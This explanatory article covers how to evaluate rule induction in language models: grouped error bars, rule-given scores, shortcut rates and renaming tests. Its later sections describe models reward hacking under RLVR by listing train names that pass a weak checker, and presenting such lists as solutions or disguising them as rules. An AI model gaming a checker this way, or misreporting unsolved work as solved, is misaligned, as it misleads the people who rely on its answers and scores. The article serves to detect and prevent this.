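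In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) fitted curves of this kind to more than 6,000 language model checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. They used loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, instead of accuracy. Models pretrained on the same data fell on nearly the same curve regardless of size. Even very different architectures shifted the curve only slightly, but changing the pretraining data shifted it substantially. The tests were general benchmarks, not held-out rules, but the result agrees with the finding from image classification that a line fitted to models trained on one dataset may not be a reliable standard for a model trained on another.

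Boglioni and colleagues applied the subtraction within training runs. At each checkpoint, they predicted the score on a new dataset from the score on the tuning dataset, then subtracted the prediction from the actual score. For some pairs of new datasets, checkpoints that beat the prediction on one tended to beat it on the other, while for other pairs they tended to fall below it on the other. The pattern also changed from model to model. If generalisation were a single ability, checkpoints that beat the prediction on one new dataset would tend to beat it on all the others. A positive result on one held-out set is therefore weak evidence about a second, which is a reason to build several.

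A close linear fit between T and H can mislead. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a fit can arise from pooling many kinds of unfamiliar example, and can break down on some coherent subsets of them. An average over twenty held-out rules could likewise fall on the line while three of the rules fall far below it. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many tests with a good fit never include a change that makes the shortcut harmful. On such a test, a model can score exactly as the line predicts and still depend on the shortcut.

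The line can also slope downwards. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can make the two scores move in opposite directions. A study with one model and one baseline has too few models to fit a line, so it can report relative robustness but not effective robustness.

### Uncertainty: count rules, not problems

Uncertainty in T and H carries over to every measure above, and evaluators often understate it. A model tends to get most problems under a rule right if it has found the rule and to fail many of them if it has missed it, so fifty problems under one rule are much less informative than fifty problems under fifty rules.

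Here is an invented example. A test has 20 held-out rules with 50 problems each. The model's mean accuracy is 60%, and its averages on the individual rules have a standard deviation of 25 points. The standard error, which estimates how far the mean would typically stray if the evaluator drew another 20 rules of the same sort, is

25 / √20 ≈ 5.6 points.

Treating the 1,000 problems as independent gives instead

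√(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000) ≈ 0.015, or about 1.5 points.

A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors either side of the estimate, so the interval for H is about 49% to 71% under the first calculation and 57% to 63% under the second. Only the first interval is a fair estimate for rules in general.

Survey statisticians have a formula for the factor by which correlation within groups reduces the effective sample size. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives it as 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the number of problems per group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. In the invented example, ρ is about 0.245 and the factor is 13, so the 1,000 problems provide about as much information as 77 independent ones.

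Writing more problems for the same 20 rules would barely reduce the standard error, which would still be about 5.4 points even with unlimited problems per rule. Spreading the original 1,000 problems over 100 rules, ten per rule, would reduce it to about 2.8 points.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this kind of grouping for language-model tests in general and gives a formula that also handles groups of unequal size. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error for an Anthropic model was 1.34 when he grouped questions by passage and 0.44 when he did not. Repeated answers to one problem, like problems under one rule, are not independent, so if a model attempts each problem ten times, the ten results should first be averaged into one.

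The gap needs a standard error of its own. T and H come from different rules, so their errors combine as

SE of G = √[(SE of T)² + (SE of H)²].

Suppose the invented model averages 75% on 50 training rules, with a standard deviation of 15 points between rules. The standard error is 2.1 points for T, the average training score, and 6.0 points for the gap. The 15-point gap then has a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 27 points.

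ΔH can be more precise because the baseline and the trained model are tested on the same rules. The evaluator finds the change on each rule, then calculates the standard error from the standard deviation of those changes. If each model's score had a standard error of 5.6 points and their results on the 20 rules had a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of ΔH would be 3.5 points. Ignoring the pairing would give 7.9 points.

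### Resampling by rule

Ratios, log-odds and effective robustness have no equally simple formula, so evaluators usually use the bootstrap, which simulates new test sets by resampling the existing one. The evaluator randomly draws 20 rules from the 20 in the test, with replacement, so some rules appear more than once and others not at all. Each drawn rule brings all its problems with it. The evaluator recalculates the measure, repeats this thousands of times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. If the measure includes T, the evaluator also resamples the training rules separately each time.

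*Beyond Detection* (2026), which tests language models as a defence against online manipulation, applies this procedure to 20 families of scenarios, with 10,000 repetitions and the same draws for every model to keep comparisons paired. *RideWay* (2026), a test of models that carry out tasks with software tools, resamples its 14 held-out tasks rather than individual attempts.

Resampling template families instead of individual tasks can change the conclusion. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) compares a small data-analysis agent with a larger model on tasks generated from templates. The agent was ahead by 23.7 points. The interval for that lead excluded zero when tasks were resampled, but ran from −12.5 to +56.2 points when template families were resampled.

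What to resample depends on the claim. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) describes the options for SWE-bench, a family of programming tests whose tasks come from a limited number of software repositories. Resampling tasks within each repository suits a claim about a fixed mix of repositories, while resampling whole repositories accounts for effects shared by tasks in the same repository. On one version of the test, the leading tier contained 12 models under the first method and 4 under the second. For the invented rule set, a claim about these 20 rules alone would have a standard error of only 1.3 points, but a claim that the model can induce rules of this sort should use the standard error of 5.6 points. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) resamples at both levels, drawing groups first and then cases within each group.

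With few rules, even the right bootstrap gives intervals that are too narrow. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* calls its own family-level interval unreliable because it rests on ten families, and *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50 groups for the standard formulas. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) checked the methods on simulated tests with a known true accuracy. On small tests with grouped questions, the ordinary, grouped and bootstrap intervals all missed that accuracy more often than they should have.

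The method that worked was a Bayesian model of the groups. Applied to rules, it assumes that the language model has an overall accuracy and that its accuracy on each rule varies around that figure. The Bayesian model estimates the amount of variation from the data, then finds the range of overall accuracies that fit the observed results. Bowyer and colleagues provide short code for the calculation, which takes almost no computation compared with running the test.

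## Does a large gap prove a shortcut, and does a small gap rule one out?

Neither inference is safe. A model can lose many points on held-out rules because they are harder, because the problems look unfamiliar, or because it finds the right rule but applies it badly. It can also score well on held-out rules without having worked out any of them.

### Harder rules

*HERO'S JOURNEY* contains a large gap that training on the rules cannot explain. Four of its tasks are weapon puzzles like the one described earlier. In the other four, the player must infer which extra steps a quest needs, such as performing a ritual, and when to take them. Zheng and colleagues trained no model on either group, yet GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, averaged 0.69 on the weapon tasks and 0.21 on the step tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards success in few attempts. If an evaluator had trained this model on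 the weapon tasks and held out the step tasks, a gap of 0.48 would have existed before training.

Testing the baseline model reveals a difference of this kind if the baseline is the same model before training. In *MATHEMAGIC*, a test built on altered arithmetic, O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025) tuned the open model Qwen2.5 7B on eight altered rules and tested it on a ninth. The tuned model beat the comparison model by 31.3 points when the ninth rule flipped the sign of every result, but lost by 25.5 points when the rule swapped two digits. However, they had tuned the raw version of Qwen and compared it with the "Instruct" version, which has had extra training in following instructions. Each figure therefore mixes the effect of the eight rules with the effect of the missing instruction training, so neither is a ΔH.

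A better comparison uses another copy of the raw model, which O'Brien and colleagues tuned on all nine rules in the same experiments. On new sign-flipping problems, this copy beat the comparison model by 55.1 points. Subtracting the lead of the copy tuned without the sign-flipping rule cancels out the comparison model. The result is that including the rule in training added about 24 points. Both copies were tested on the same rule, so differences in difficulty between rules cannot explain the gain.

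Human scores are another check on difficulty. People averaged 0.683 on the weapon tasks in *HERO'S JOURNEY* and 0.595 on the step tasks, a drop of about 9 points. GPT-5.4-mini's drop was 48 points, so the difficulty people had with the step tasks leaves about 39 points unexplained. But the human figures come from only seven participants, who each attempted one version of a task. Tasks that are equally hard for people can also be unequally hard for a model, for reasons unrelated to shortcuts.

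### Unfamiliar formats

A model's score can fall sharply when only the presentation changes. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave models 480 puzzles from ConceptARC, a test in which the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a change and must make the same change to a new grid. The models received each puzzle once as text, with numbers standing for colours, and once as images. OpenAI's o3, which could run Python code in both versions, produced the right grid for 75.6% of the puzzles in text and 29.2% in images. The rules were identical, so the 46-point difference came from the format.

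Beger and colleagues also asked the models to state each rule. Given images, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles, more than it solved. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro stated the intended rule for 23.5% and solved 5.8%. The models had evidently found some rules that they could not turn into a correct grid, and they often had trouble reading a grid's dimensions from the image. An evaluator who presented held-out rules only as images would have underestimated how often these models could find a rule. Presenting the training rules as images too would reveal the problem, since T would fall along with H.

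Length is part of the format too. Yang and colleagues trained small transformers to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each numerical result. One network, which wrote out all its working in a single sequence, trained on workings of up to 595 tokens (the units in which it reads text). It scored 99.6% on new problems in the upper half of that range. On problems that used the same functions but needed longer workings, it scored 79.0% when they were up to a quarter longer than the limit and 14.2% when they were one and a half to two times the limit.

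Yang and colleagues note that such errors "do not by themselves identify" what the network learned. It may have relied on a shortcut. But the network also learns a separate code for each position in a sequence, and the codes for later positions were not trained, which might be enough to make it fail on long workings.

They measured the effect of length more directly in a second network, which solves each subproblem in a separate, shorter context. It scored 76.4% on workings more than five times the limit, and 85.0% when they kept only test problems whose subproblems were no longer than those in training. Unfamiliar subproblem lengths therefore accounted for roughly 9 of the 24 points it lost.

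### Finding a rule and applying it

To answer correctly, a model must find the rule and then apply it, and H does not show which step failed. The rule-given score is the model's score on the held-out problems when the prompt states the rule, so the model only has to apply it.

O'Brien and colleagues designed their test to allow this comparison. They took calculations from a well-known set of school mathematics problems and altered the arithmetic in nine ways, such as making the plus sign mean multiplication or adding 5 to every result. They made five test sets of 405 questions each. Some prompts contain only worked examples under the altered rule, while others state the rule, with or without examples.

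Most models scored higher when given only the rule than when given only 512 examples. GPT-4o-mini scored 71.4% with the rule and 47.3% with the examples, and Qwen2.5 72B scored 81.7% and 51.3%. GPT-5, the strongest model in the test, was the exception, scoring 83.7% with the rule and 87.7% with the examples. The advantage of being told the rule therefore varies by model, so the rule-given score should be measured separately for each one.

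A comparison between no examples and 512 also changes the length of the prompt, and long prompts can do harm. Llama3 8B improved with more examples at first, then dropped sharply after 128. It is cleaner to keep the 512 examples and add only the rule, as in these results for Qwen2.5 72B:

| Altered rule | Examples only | Examples and the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the first number with a trigonometric value | 30.7% | 99.6% |
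| Reverse the digits of every number | 24.9% | 85.3% |
| Write the result in another number base | 36.0% | 43.6% |

Stating the rule recovers 60 of the 75 missing points for reversed digits, so the model's main trouble there was finding the rule. It recovers only 8 of the 64 missing points for base conversion, which looks like the easiest of the three when the model sees only examples. The model would have failed most base conversion questions even if it had found the rule every time, so its low score there is weak evidence about induction.

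The rule-given score is not a strict upper limit. One of the nine rules rotates the digits of each number, and Qwen2.5 72B did worse on it when the prompt stated the rule. Many rotations leave a number unchanged (rotating 52 by two places gives 52), and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that announcing a new rule made the model less likely to answer with the same number. A low rule-given score can therefore mean that the model misread the statement, as Gangloff and Hůla's network may have done with symbolic descriptions. It is sensible to try several wordings.

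A model may also apply a rule that fits the examples but isn't the one the evaluator intended. To find such cases, O'Brien and colleagues had another language model convert the explanation for each answer marked wrong into a short program. They counted the answer as correct if the program reproduced every example and the model's answer to the question. With one example per question, this raised GPT-5's score by 59 points. With 16 or more examples, it made almost no difference, because few other rules still fitted.

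### Wrong answers that match a shortcut

These controls can rule out innocent explanations for a gap, but they do not identify what the model did instead. Stronger evidence comes from the wrong answers themselves. If someone can name a suspected shortcut, they can work out its answer to every test problem in advance and count how often the model gives that answer:

shortcut rate = (problems on which the model gives the shortcut's answer) / (all test problems).

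Some shortcuts predict only the kind of answer a model will give, such as a list of the examples instead of a rule. For these shortcuts, the count includes every answer of that kind. The rate is most informative on problems where the shortcut and the intended rule lead to different answers.

Yang and colleagues tested this under conditions where they knew the shortcut, because they had planted it. In one of their six experiments, every problem has the form

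add(square(square(Z)), Y),

where Z is itself an expression with value z. In training, they always set Y to the last digit of z − z⁴, which makes the final answer equal to z. If z is 3, squaring twice gives 81, which becomes 1. Y is then 2, and the answer is 3. A network can do the arithmetic, or it can copy the 3 that already appears in the working. At test, Yang and colleagues chose Y afresh. If Y is now 7, the right answer is 8, but copying still gives 3.

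Both networks trained on the same expressions, but only the one that writes all its working in one sequence has access to the planted cue. The other solves each subproblem separately, so at the final step it receives only the 1 that results from squaring twice. It cannot recover z from that 1, because 1, 3, 7 and 9 all give the same result. The table gives both networks' results on 300 test problems per experiment, in which the cue no longer predicts the answer.

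| Planted cue | Accuracy, cue visible | Shortcut rate, cue visible | Accuracy, cue hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| A value from deep in the working | 7.0% | 92.7% | 87.3% |
| A number calculated in a side step | 0.3% | 99.3% | 86.0% |
| Last digit of the sum of the first three intermediate results | 10.3% | 88.0% | 95.7% |
| Last digit of the sum of the last three intermediate results | 1.0% | 79.7% | 99.7% |
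| Last digit of the sum of the positions where an intermediate result is 0 | 14.7% | 69.7% | 97.0% |
| Whether the answer is at an even or odd position | 9.7% | 90.3% | 99.7% |

With the cue intact, the first network had scored at least 99.7% in every experiment. The shortcut rate shows what it had learned, whereas accuracy alone would show only that it had not learned the intended rule. In the first five experiments, random digits would match the cue about 10% of the time, far below even the lowest shortcut rate of 69.7% (95% interval roughly 64% to 75%).

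In the last experiment, the answer is either true or false, so every wrong answer must match the cue and the shortcut rate gives no information beyond the accuracy. The accuracy is still informative because it is far below the 50% expected from guessing. In the fourth experiment, by contrast, at least 19% of the answers were neither correct nor what the shortcut would produce, so the planted cue does not explain all the errors.

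The second network shows that the test problems were solvable and that the training data were sufficient for learning the rule. Its accuracy in the first experiment fell from 100% to 87.3%, so the new problems may have been somewhat harder, which could account for a small part of the first network's 93-point fall. The comparison is imperfect because the networks differ in more than access to the cue. The second network also processes shorter contexts and trains on many small pieces of each expression.

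A control model of this type must be able to learn the rule but unable to recover the cue. Yang and colleagues discarded two other kinds of experiment that did not meet these requirements. In one, the second network could reconstruct the cue from its input and learn the same shortcut. In the other, the second network's input did not determine the answer, so it could fail even when no shortcut was involved.

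These networks were small, and the researchers knew which shortcut to look for. With a full-size language model, researchers have to guess the shortcut first, and a low rate rules out only the one they guessed.

In *MATHEMAGIC*, a natural candidate for a shortcut is ordinary arithmetic, which every language model has been trained on. On 400 of the 2,025 questions, ordinary arithmetic gives the right answer by coincidence (2 + 2 is still 4 if the plus sign means multiplication), so those questions cannot show whether a model is using the shortcut. On questions where ordinary arithmetic gives a wrong answer, Qwen2.5 14B gave that answer 11.1% of the time after eight examples and 14.5% after 64. The model made many more mistakes than that, so most of its errors had some other source.

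O'Brien and colleagues also checked whether the model was treating the examples as noise. When each example followed a different altered rule, so that no single rule fitted them all, the model reverted to ordinary arithmetic much more often than with consistent examples, 21.0% of the time with eight examples and 44.5% with 64. Evidently it had been using the consistent examples, even when it got the rule wrong.

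Familiar symbols still reduced accuracy. When the altered rule exchanged the meanings of the arithmetic signs, Qwen2.5 72B scored 44.5% with 512 examples. When the researchers replaced the signs with letters, so that 5 + 4 became 5 A 4, it scored 99.6%. The model had to learn what each symbol meant from examples in both versions, but with the signs it also had to ignore a meaning it had already learned. A general inability to infer which operation a symbol stands for therefore doesn't explain its low score with the signs.

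### Good scores without the rule

A small gap can mean that training achieved little on either set of rules. In the study by O'Brien and colleagues, the tuned model scored 21.4 points below the comparison model on new digit-swapping problems when training included the digit-swapping rule, and 25.5 points below when it didn't. That gap of about 4 points is much smaller than the 24-point gap for sign-flipping, yet the model did well on sign-flipping even without having trained on it.

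A shortcut can also work on the held-out rules. Ordinary arithmetic gives the right answer to 65% of the digit-rotation questions, so a model that used only ordinary arithmetic could score 65% on this rule. If the same shortcut also scored 65% on the training rules, the gap would be zero. When a score does not improve with more examples, the model may not be using them. Qwen2.5 72B's score on digit rotation barely changed however many examples it was given, and the researchers concluded that it was mostly giving the ordinary answer.

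The ConceptARC puzzles give subtler cases. In one, the solver sees a row of colours and has to return the middle one. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 instead found the least common colour codes and took the second smallest of them, or the only one if there was just one. The codes are arbitrary numbers, but this rule fitted all the examples and gave the right answer to the test. Beger and colleagues found that about 27% of o3's correct grids in the text version came with an unintended or incorrect rule. For people the figure was about 7%, although the researchers could not classify roughly a fifth of the rules that people gave with correct grids.

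A rule about colour codes that gives the right answer for one grid of a puzzle may fail on the next.

In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) measured how consistently models solve different test grids of the same puzzle. They generated 1,600 new puzzles, each with three examples and ten test grids. Qwen3.5-27B, the best model they tested, solved 63.48% of the test grids. It solved at least one in 93.21% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23.17%.

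If Qwen3.5-27B had either found a puzzle's rule and solved every grid or missed it and solved none, it would have solved all ten grids in about 63% of the puzzles. If its success on each grid had been independent of its success on the others, it would have solved all ten in 0.6348¹⁰, or about 1%, of the puzzles. The actual figure, 23%, lies between the two. Some of the failures may be slips in applying a rule the model had found, so 23% is not the share of rules it induced. Still, with only one test problem per rule, the model could have received credit for many rules that it could not apply consistently.

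Unsolvable grids are unlikely to explain most of this, since in 68.88% of the puzzles, at least one of the tested models solved each of the ten grids. The number of examples made a large difference for a small network that Mondorf and colleagues trained directly on the puzzles. It solved all ten grids in 2% of the puzzles with three examples of each, and in 58.3% with 24. They suggest that three examples may have left the network with partial rules or shortcuts.

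### Copying from similar examples

A model can also succeed without a rule by adjusting the answer to a similar example, as the models in *MIRAGE* appeared to do. *MIRAGE* tested this with lists of numbers. One rule replaces the first two numbers with the sum of the last two, so [3, 4, 7] becomes [11, 11, 7]. A model that has just seen [3, 3, 7] become [10, 10, 7] is already close to the answer.

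In one experiment, GPT-4o received five examples of a rule for lists of five numbers, which varied in how similar they were to the test list. With randomly chosen examples, it answered 66% of the questions correctly. When every number in every example was within 1 of its counterpart in the test list, it scored 84%. When every number differed from its counterpart by more than 1, it scored 49%. The kinds of rule were the same in all three conditions, so some of the model's success depended on having examples similar to the test list.

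However, GPT-4o still got about half the answers right without near neighbours, which counts against simple copying. In the same study, changing one of three examples to break the rule cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 66% to 15%. Copying just the nearest example would have misled it only about a third of the time, so it was probably combining information from several examples.

These results are for models from 2024, but the check is still useful. An evaluator can choose test cases that are far from all the examples and see whether H holds up.

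The two scores in *HERO'S JOURNEY*, for efficient play and for stating the rule, allow a similar check on newer models. Zheng and colleagues calculate the first by multiplying the success rate by an efficiency term,

(n/t − 1) / (n − 1),

where n is the number of options a player might have to try and t is the number of attempts the player needed. If five weapon sizes are possible, success on the first attempt earns 1, success on the third earns about 0.17, and success on the fifth earns 0. Another language model grades the stated rule.

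Across 48 model-task pairs (six models on eight tasks), models that stated the rule better also tended to play more efficiently. The rank correlation was 0.54, compared with 0.85 for people. For the step tasks alone, the models' correlation was 0.36, too weak to distinguish confidently from zero with so few pairs. The 48 pairs are also not independent, since each model appears eight times.

Some models played fairly well without stating the rule. On a task where one type of guardian is an exception to the general pattern, Gemini-3.1-Flash scored 0.60 for play and 0 for explanation. By contrast, people who missed a rule generally could not play efficiently.

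Part of the models' apparent success is no better than guessing. Trying the options in random order without repeating any requires no understanding of the rule, but it scores an average of 0.29 with six options and 0.42 with three. On the six-option task, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemini-3.1-Flash both scored 0.29. On one three-option task, Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.41 and Llama-4 scored 0.42, and neither ever stated the rule.

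Copying an item from the examples can beat guessing when the right item is among them. Zheng and colleagues calculated how often a player would succeed by picking at random from the items in the examples. If the examples show four different weapons and one is correct, that player succeeds a quarter of the time. The researchers then gave two models different amounts of evidence about each rule. On the six-option task, the models' scores rose and fell with this copying success rate, even as the evidence for the rule increased. On four other tasks, scores mostly rose until the examples were sufficient to identify the rule and then levelled off, as expected if the models were inferring it.

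Changing the evidence in this way is a stronger test than asking the model for an explanation. A model might use a rule it cannot put into words, or state a rule correctly and then fail to apply it. But if its score rises only when the examples are sufficient to identify the rule, copying is much less likely to be the cause.

### Reading the scores together

The table below combines T and H with the rule-given score and the shortcut rate. T, H and the rule-given score are "high" or "low" relative to guessing. The shortcut rate is measured only on held-out problems where the shortcut and the intended rule disagree, and it is "high" when it is well above the rate of accidental matches.

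| T | H | Rule-given score | Shortcut rate | Most likely reading | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | High | High | The model uses the named shortcut. | Hide the cue or break its link with the answer. |
| High | Low | High | Low | The model can apply the held-out rules but does not find them. It may rely on stored training rules or an unnamed shortcut, or the rules may be harder to infer. | Compare the baseline model and human scores. |
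| High | Low | Low | Low | The model has trouble applying the rules or reading the format, so H is weak evidence about induction. | Test the training rules in the held-out format. |
| High | Low | Low | High | The shortcut persists even when the prompt states the rule. | Reword the rule and replace familiar symbols. |
| High | High | High | Low | The model may be inducing the rules, or copying, or using a shortcut nobody has named. | Use several problems per rule, far from the examples. |
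| High | High | High | High | The shortcut gives the right answer to most held-out problems. | Add problems on which the shortcut fails. |
| Low | Low | High | Low | The model finds neither set of rules, so a small gap is uninformative. | Check that the examples identify the rule. |

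## Can renaming the objects in a problem expose a shortcut?

Renaming exposes a shortcut that depends on the objects' names. If a model lists the eastbound trains by name instead of finding what they have in common, its answer fails once the trains are renamed. A rule about colours or lengths works as well as before. Helff and colleagues used this difference to build a test called isomorphic perturbation testing. "Isomorphic" means that the renamed problem has exactly the same structure as the original. The test needs only the model's final answer, so evaluators can use it on closed models, whose weights and full reasoning they cannot inspect.

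### One answer, two checks

The simplest example has two trains. Train0 pulls a red car, car0, and goes east. Train1 pulls a blue car, car1, and goes west. The model must write a rule that identifies eastbound trains in Prolog, a programming language for logic, so that a checking program can run the rule and compare the resulting labels with the correct ones.

1. The model writes one answer. It might be a general rule, "a train is eastbound if it has a red car", or a list, "train0 is eastbound and train1 is westbound".
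2. The checking program applies the answer to the original trains. The rule and the list both label the two trains correctly, so both pass.
3. The program renames the trains t1 and t2 and their cars c1 and c2, but leaves the colours alone. It then applies the same answer again. The rule still picks out t1, which has the red car. The list has no entry for t1, and the program counts a train as eastbound only if the answer implies that it is, so the list fails.

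An answer that passes the first check and fails the second counts as a shortcut.

The new names never appear in the model's prompt. If the model were given the renamed problem as a new prompt, it could list t1 and t2 and pass again. Changing the symbols in the prompt, as O'Brien and colleagues did when they replaced arithmetic signs with letters, instead tests whether familiar symbols affect how the model solves the problem.

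The cars need new names too, because a model can list trains by naming their cars. On one problem, GPT-5 answered that a train is eastbound if it has one particular named car, or another named car, and so on. Each car belongs to only one train, so the answer lists trains in the form of a rule. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may push models to conceal their shortcuts in this way. A simpler explanation is that the prompt published with the benchmark asks for a rule of the form "eastbound(Train) :- Body", and a list written this way complies.

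Comparing each answer with the hidden rule would not work as a check, because the same rule can be written in many ways. Rejecting every answer that contains a name would be too strict. For example, "A train is eastbound if it has a red car or is train0" passes both before and after renaming, since train0 has a red car anyway. But the renaming test does not distinguish partial shortcuts from complete ones. An answer with a good rule for nine eastbound trains and a named exception for the tenth fails after renaming, so it counts as a shortcut just as a complete list of names does.

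### Shortcut counts on SLR-Bench

Helff and colleagues ran the test on SLR-Bench, a large set of train puzzles. For each puzzle, the generator described in *SLR* (Helff, Omar and colleagues, 2025) chooses a hidden rule, then creates trains and labels them with the rule until there are equal numbers of eastbound and westbound trains. The benchmark has 20 levels with 50 test problems each, grouped into four tiers of 250: basic, easy, medium and hard. Problems range from two trains with one car each and a one-condition rule at level 1 to 32 trains with five or six cars each and a five-condition rule at level 20. The generator keeps the test rules out of the training set, so SLR-Bench can also serve as a held-out rule set.

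The table gives results for the hard tier. The "effort" setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers. The last column is the sum of solved problems and shortcuts.

| Model | Solved after renaming | Shortcuts, out of 250 | Score under the first check alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 30% |
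| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 68% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 77% |

If only the first check were used, GPT-5 nano, the smallest of the three models, would appear to be the best. It would also appear to do better on hard problems than on medium ones, where the same sum gives about 71%. Its shortcut rate on hard problems was 73.6%.

The benchmark's own ranking did not contain this error. Helff and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5 nano 2% in the hard tier, apparently for the same set of answers, since the token count and cost match. The 77% is the score the model would have received under a weaker checker.

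Shortcuts were much more common on harder problems. Across all the models that Helff and colleagues tested, about 460 of roughly 500 shortcuts came from the medium and hard tiers. This is partly because models fail to solve more problems in the harder tiers, and a model can only give a shortcut on a problem it doesn't solve. GPT-5 nano gave 37 shortcuts in the easy tier and 184 in the hard tier, but as a share of the problems it failed to solve, its shortcuts rose less steeply, from about 57% to 76%.

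Helff and colleagues write that models trained with RLVR "systematically abandon rule induction", but the counts also fit a model that looks for a rule and gives a list when it cannot find one. Listing doesn't lose such a model any correct answers. Its fault is that it presents the list as a solution instead of reporting that it found no rule or offering its best guess at one.

More reasoning produced more shortcuts in GPT-5 mini. Across all four tiers, its count went from 0 at low effort to 32 at medium and 83 at high. But it also solved far more problems, so the extra reasoning produced both rules and lists. The pattern does not hold for every model, as results from AIML-TUDA's *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*, a larger comparison from the group behind the test, make clear:

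| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0 | 32 | 83 |
| GPT-5 nano | 70 | 368 | 325 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 4 | 57 | 11 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2 | 5 | 4 |

Each number is a count of shortcuts out of 1,000 problems. GPT-OSS is OpenAI's family of open-weight models. In every row, medium effort produced more shortcuts than low effort, but only GPT-5 mini's count kept rising above medium effort.

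### Is RLVR responsible?

Helff and colleagues conclude that the behaviour is specific to models trained with RLVR. The eight models without such training gave no shortcuts. Among the other eight entries, GPT-5 mini at low effort and the Allen Institute for AI's open models Olmo 3 32B and Olmo 3 7B also gave none, although the 7B model solved few problems of any kind. GPT-5 nano produced 368 of the roughly 500 shortcuts.

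The division into models with and without RLVR is uncertain because OpenAI's models are closed, and Helff and colleagues mark those models' training methods as presumed. Training is documented for the Olmo models and for Mistral's open Ministral models. If the comparison includes only these, the evidence for the claim is 13 shortcuts in 1,000 answers, all from Olmo 3.1 32B.

Those 13 fit the claim. Olmo 3.1 32B had the same training set-up as Olmo 3 32B but a longer RLVR stage, and Olmo 3 32B gave no shortcuts. But the longer training seems to have changed other things too, since Olmo 3.1 32B solved 81% of the basic problems, down from 99%.

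The larger leaderboard weakens the general claim further. It has 56 entries, counting each effort setting separately, and 30 of them have no shortcuts. Gemini 3 Flash solved 80.8% of all the problems, nearly as many as GPT-5, without using any shortcuts. GPT-5.4 Mini, a later OpenAI model, solved 66% and also used none. OpenAI's models, including GPT-OSS, account for about 97% of the 1,143 shortcuts on the leaderboard. This suggests that the shortcuts come more from how OpenAI trained certain models, such as the kinds of checkers it used, than from RLVR in general. The group's own tool page, AIML-TUDA's *Isomorphic Perturbation Testing (IPT)*, states the finding more carefully, attributing the behaviour to "some LLMs".

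Other research on RLVR is divided on the same point, according to *Wrong the Same Way* (2026). In some studies, models inherit such behaviour from before the RLVR stage, and faulty checkers add little to it. In others, including the study by Helff and colleagues, training against a faulty checker amplifies the behaviour. Comparing finished models cannot settle this, because the models differ in too many ways.

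### Training with each checker

Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on SLR-Bench, changing only the checker that determined the reward. One copy was trained with rewards from the weak checker, which uses only the original names, and the other with rewards from the renaming checker. Each run used the standard Olmo 3 procedure for RLVR and lasted about 500 steps. In both runs, the researchers recorded the reward each checker would have given, out of a maximum of 10.

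The reward gap is the average reward under the weak checker minus the average reward under the renaming checker. It compares two checks of the same answers, so it differs from G, which compares scores on two sets of rules.

In the run with the weak checker, the two rewards rose and fell together until about step 250. They then diverged sharply, as the reward under the weak checker kept climbing and the reward under the renaming checker levelled off. By the end, the gap was about 3.5 points. If every answer earned either 0 or 10, this would mean about 35% of answers were shortcuts. In the run with the renaming checker, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

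This is much better evidence about cause than the comparison of finished models, because both copies started from the same model. A habit inherited from earlier training cannot by itself explain why only one of them came to give so many lists, though RLVR may have amplified a rare habit that was already there. The result also helps explain why the released Olmo 3 7B gave no shortcuts on SLR-Bench even though it went through RLVR, since the effect of RLVR depends on whether the checker accepts lists. However, the evidence comes from only one run per checker, one fairly small model and one kind of puzzle.

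It is less clear whether the renaming checker made the model better at finding rules. Helff and colleagues report that the two rewards in that run "track each other", which would be true whether both rose or both stayed flat. The experiment therefore shows that the renaming checker prevented lists of names, but not that the reward after renaming increased. This matters for anyone choosing a checker. If that reward rose well above the plateau in the other run, learning to list had held back some of the first copy's progress on rules. If it levelled off at the same height, the lists had only replaced answers that would have failed anyway.

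Training with the renaming checker also partly accounts for a gap near zero in the second run. The checker gives no reward for a list of names, so training does not encourage the model to produce one. A different shortcut that passes both checks would receive full reward and leave the gap at zero.

Evaluators can look for such weaknesses before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes testing the checker by fuzzing, which means giving a program many deliberately odd inputs to see how it responds. For the train puzzles, giving the weak checker a list of names would have revealed the problem without any training. SLR-Bench now includes both checkers, so anyone who trains a model on it can use the stronger one for training and the weaker one to measure the gap between their results.

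### Wrong rules that survive renaming

The short-car rule passes both checks in the four-train puzzle at the start because renaming leaves every car's length unchanged, so only a new train can expose it.

Renaming the trains can fail to expose a model that only lists the eastbound ones, because the model can describe each train instead of naming it: "the first car is red and short and the second is blue, or the first car is green and the third has no roof", and so on. When every train has five or six cars with many features, almost any train has a description that fits no other train in the problem. A list of such descriptions contains no names to change, and it is as useless on new trains as a list of names.

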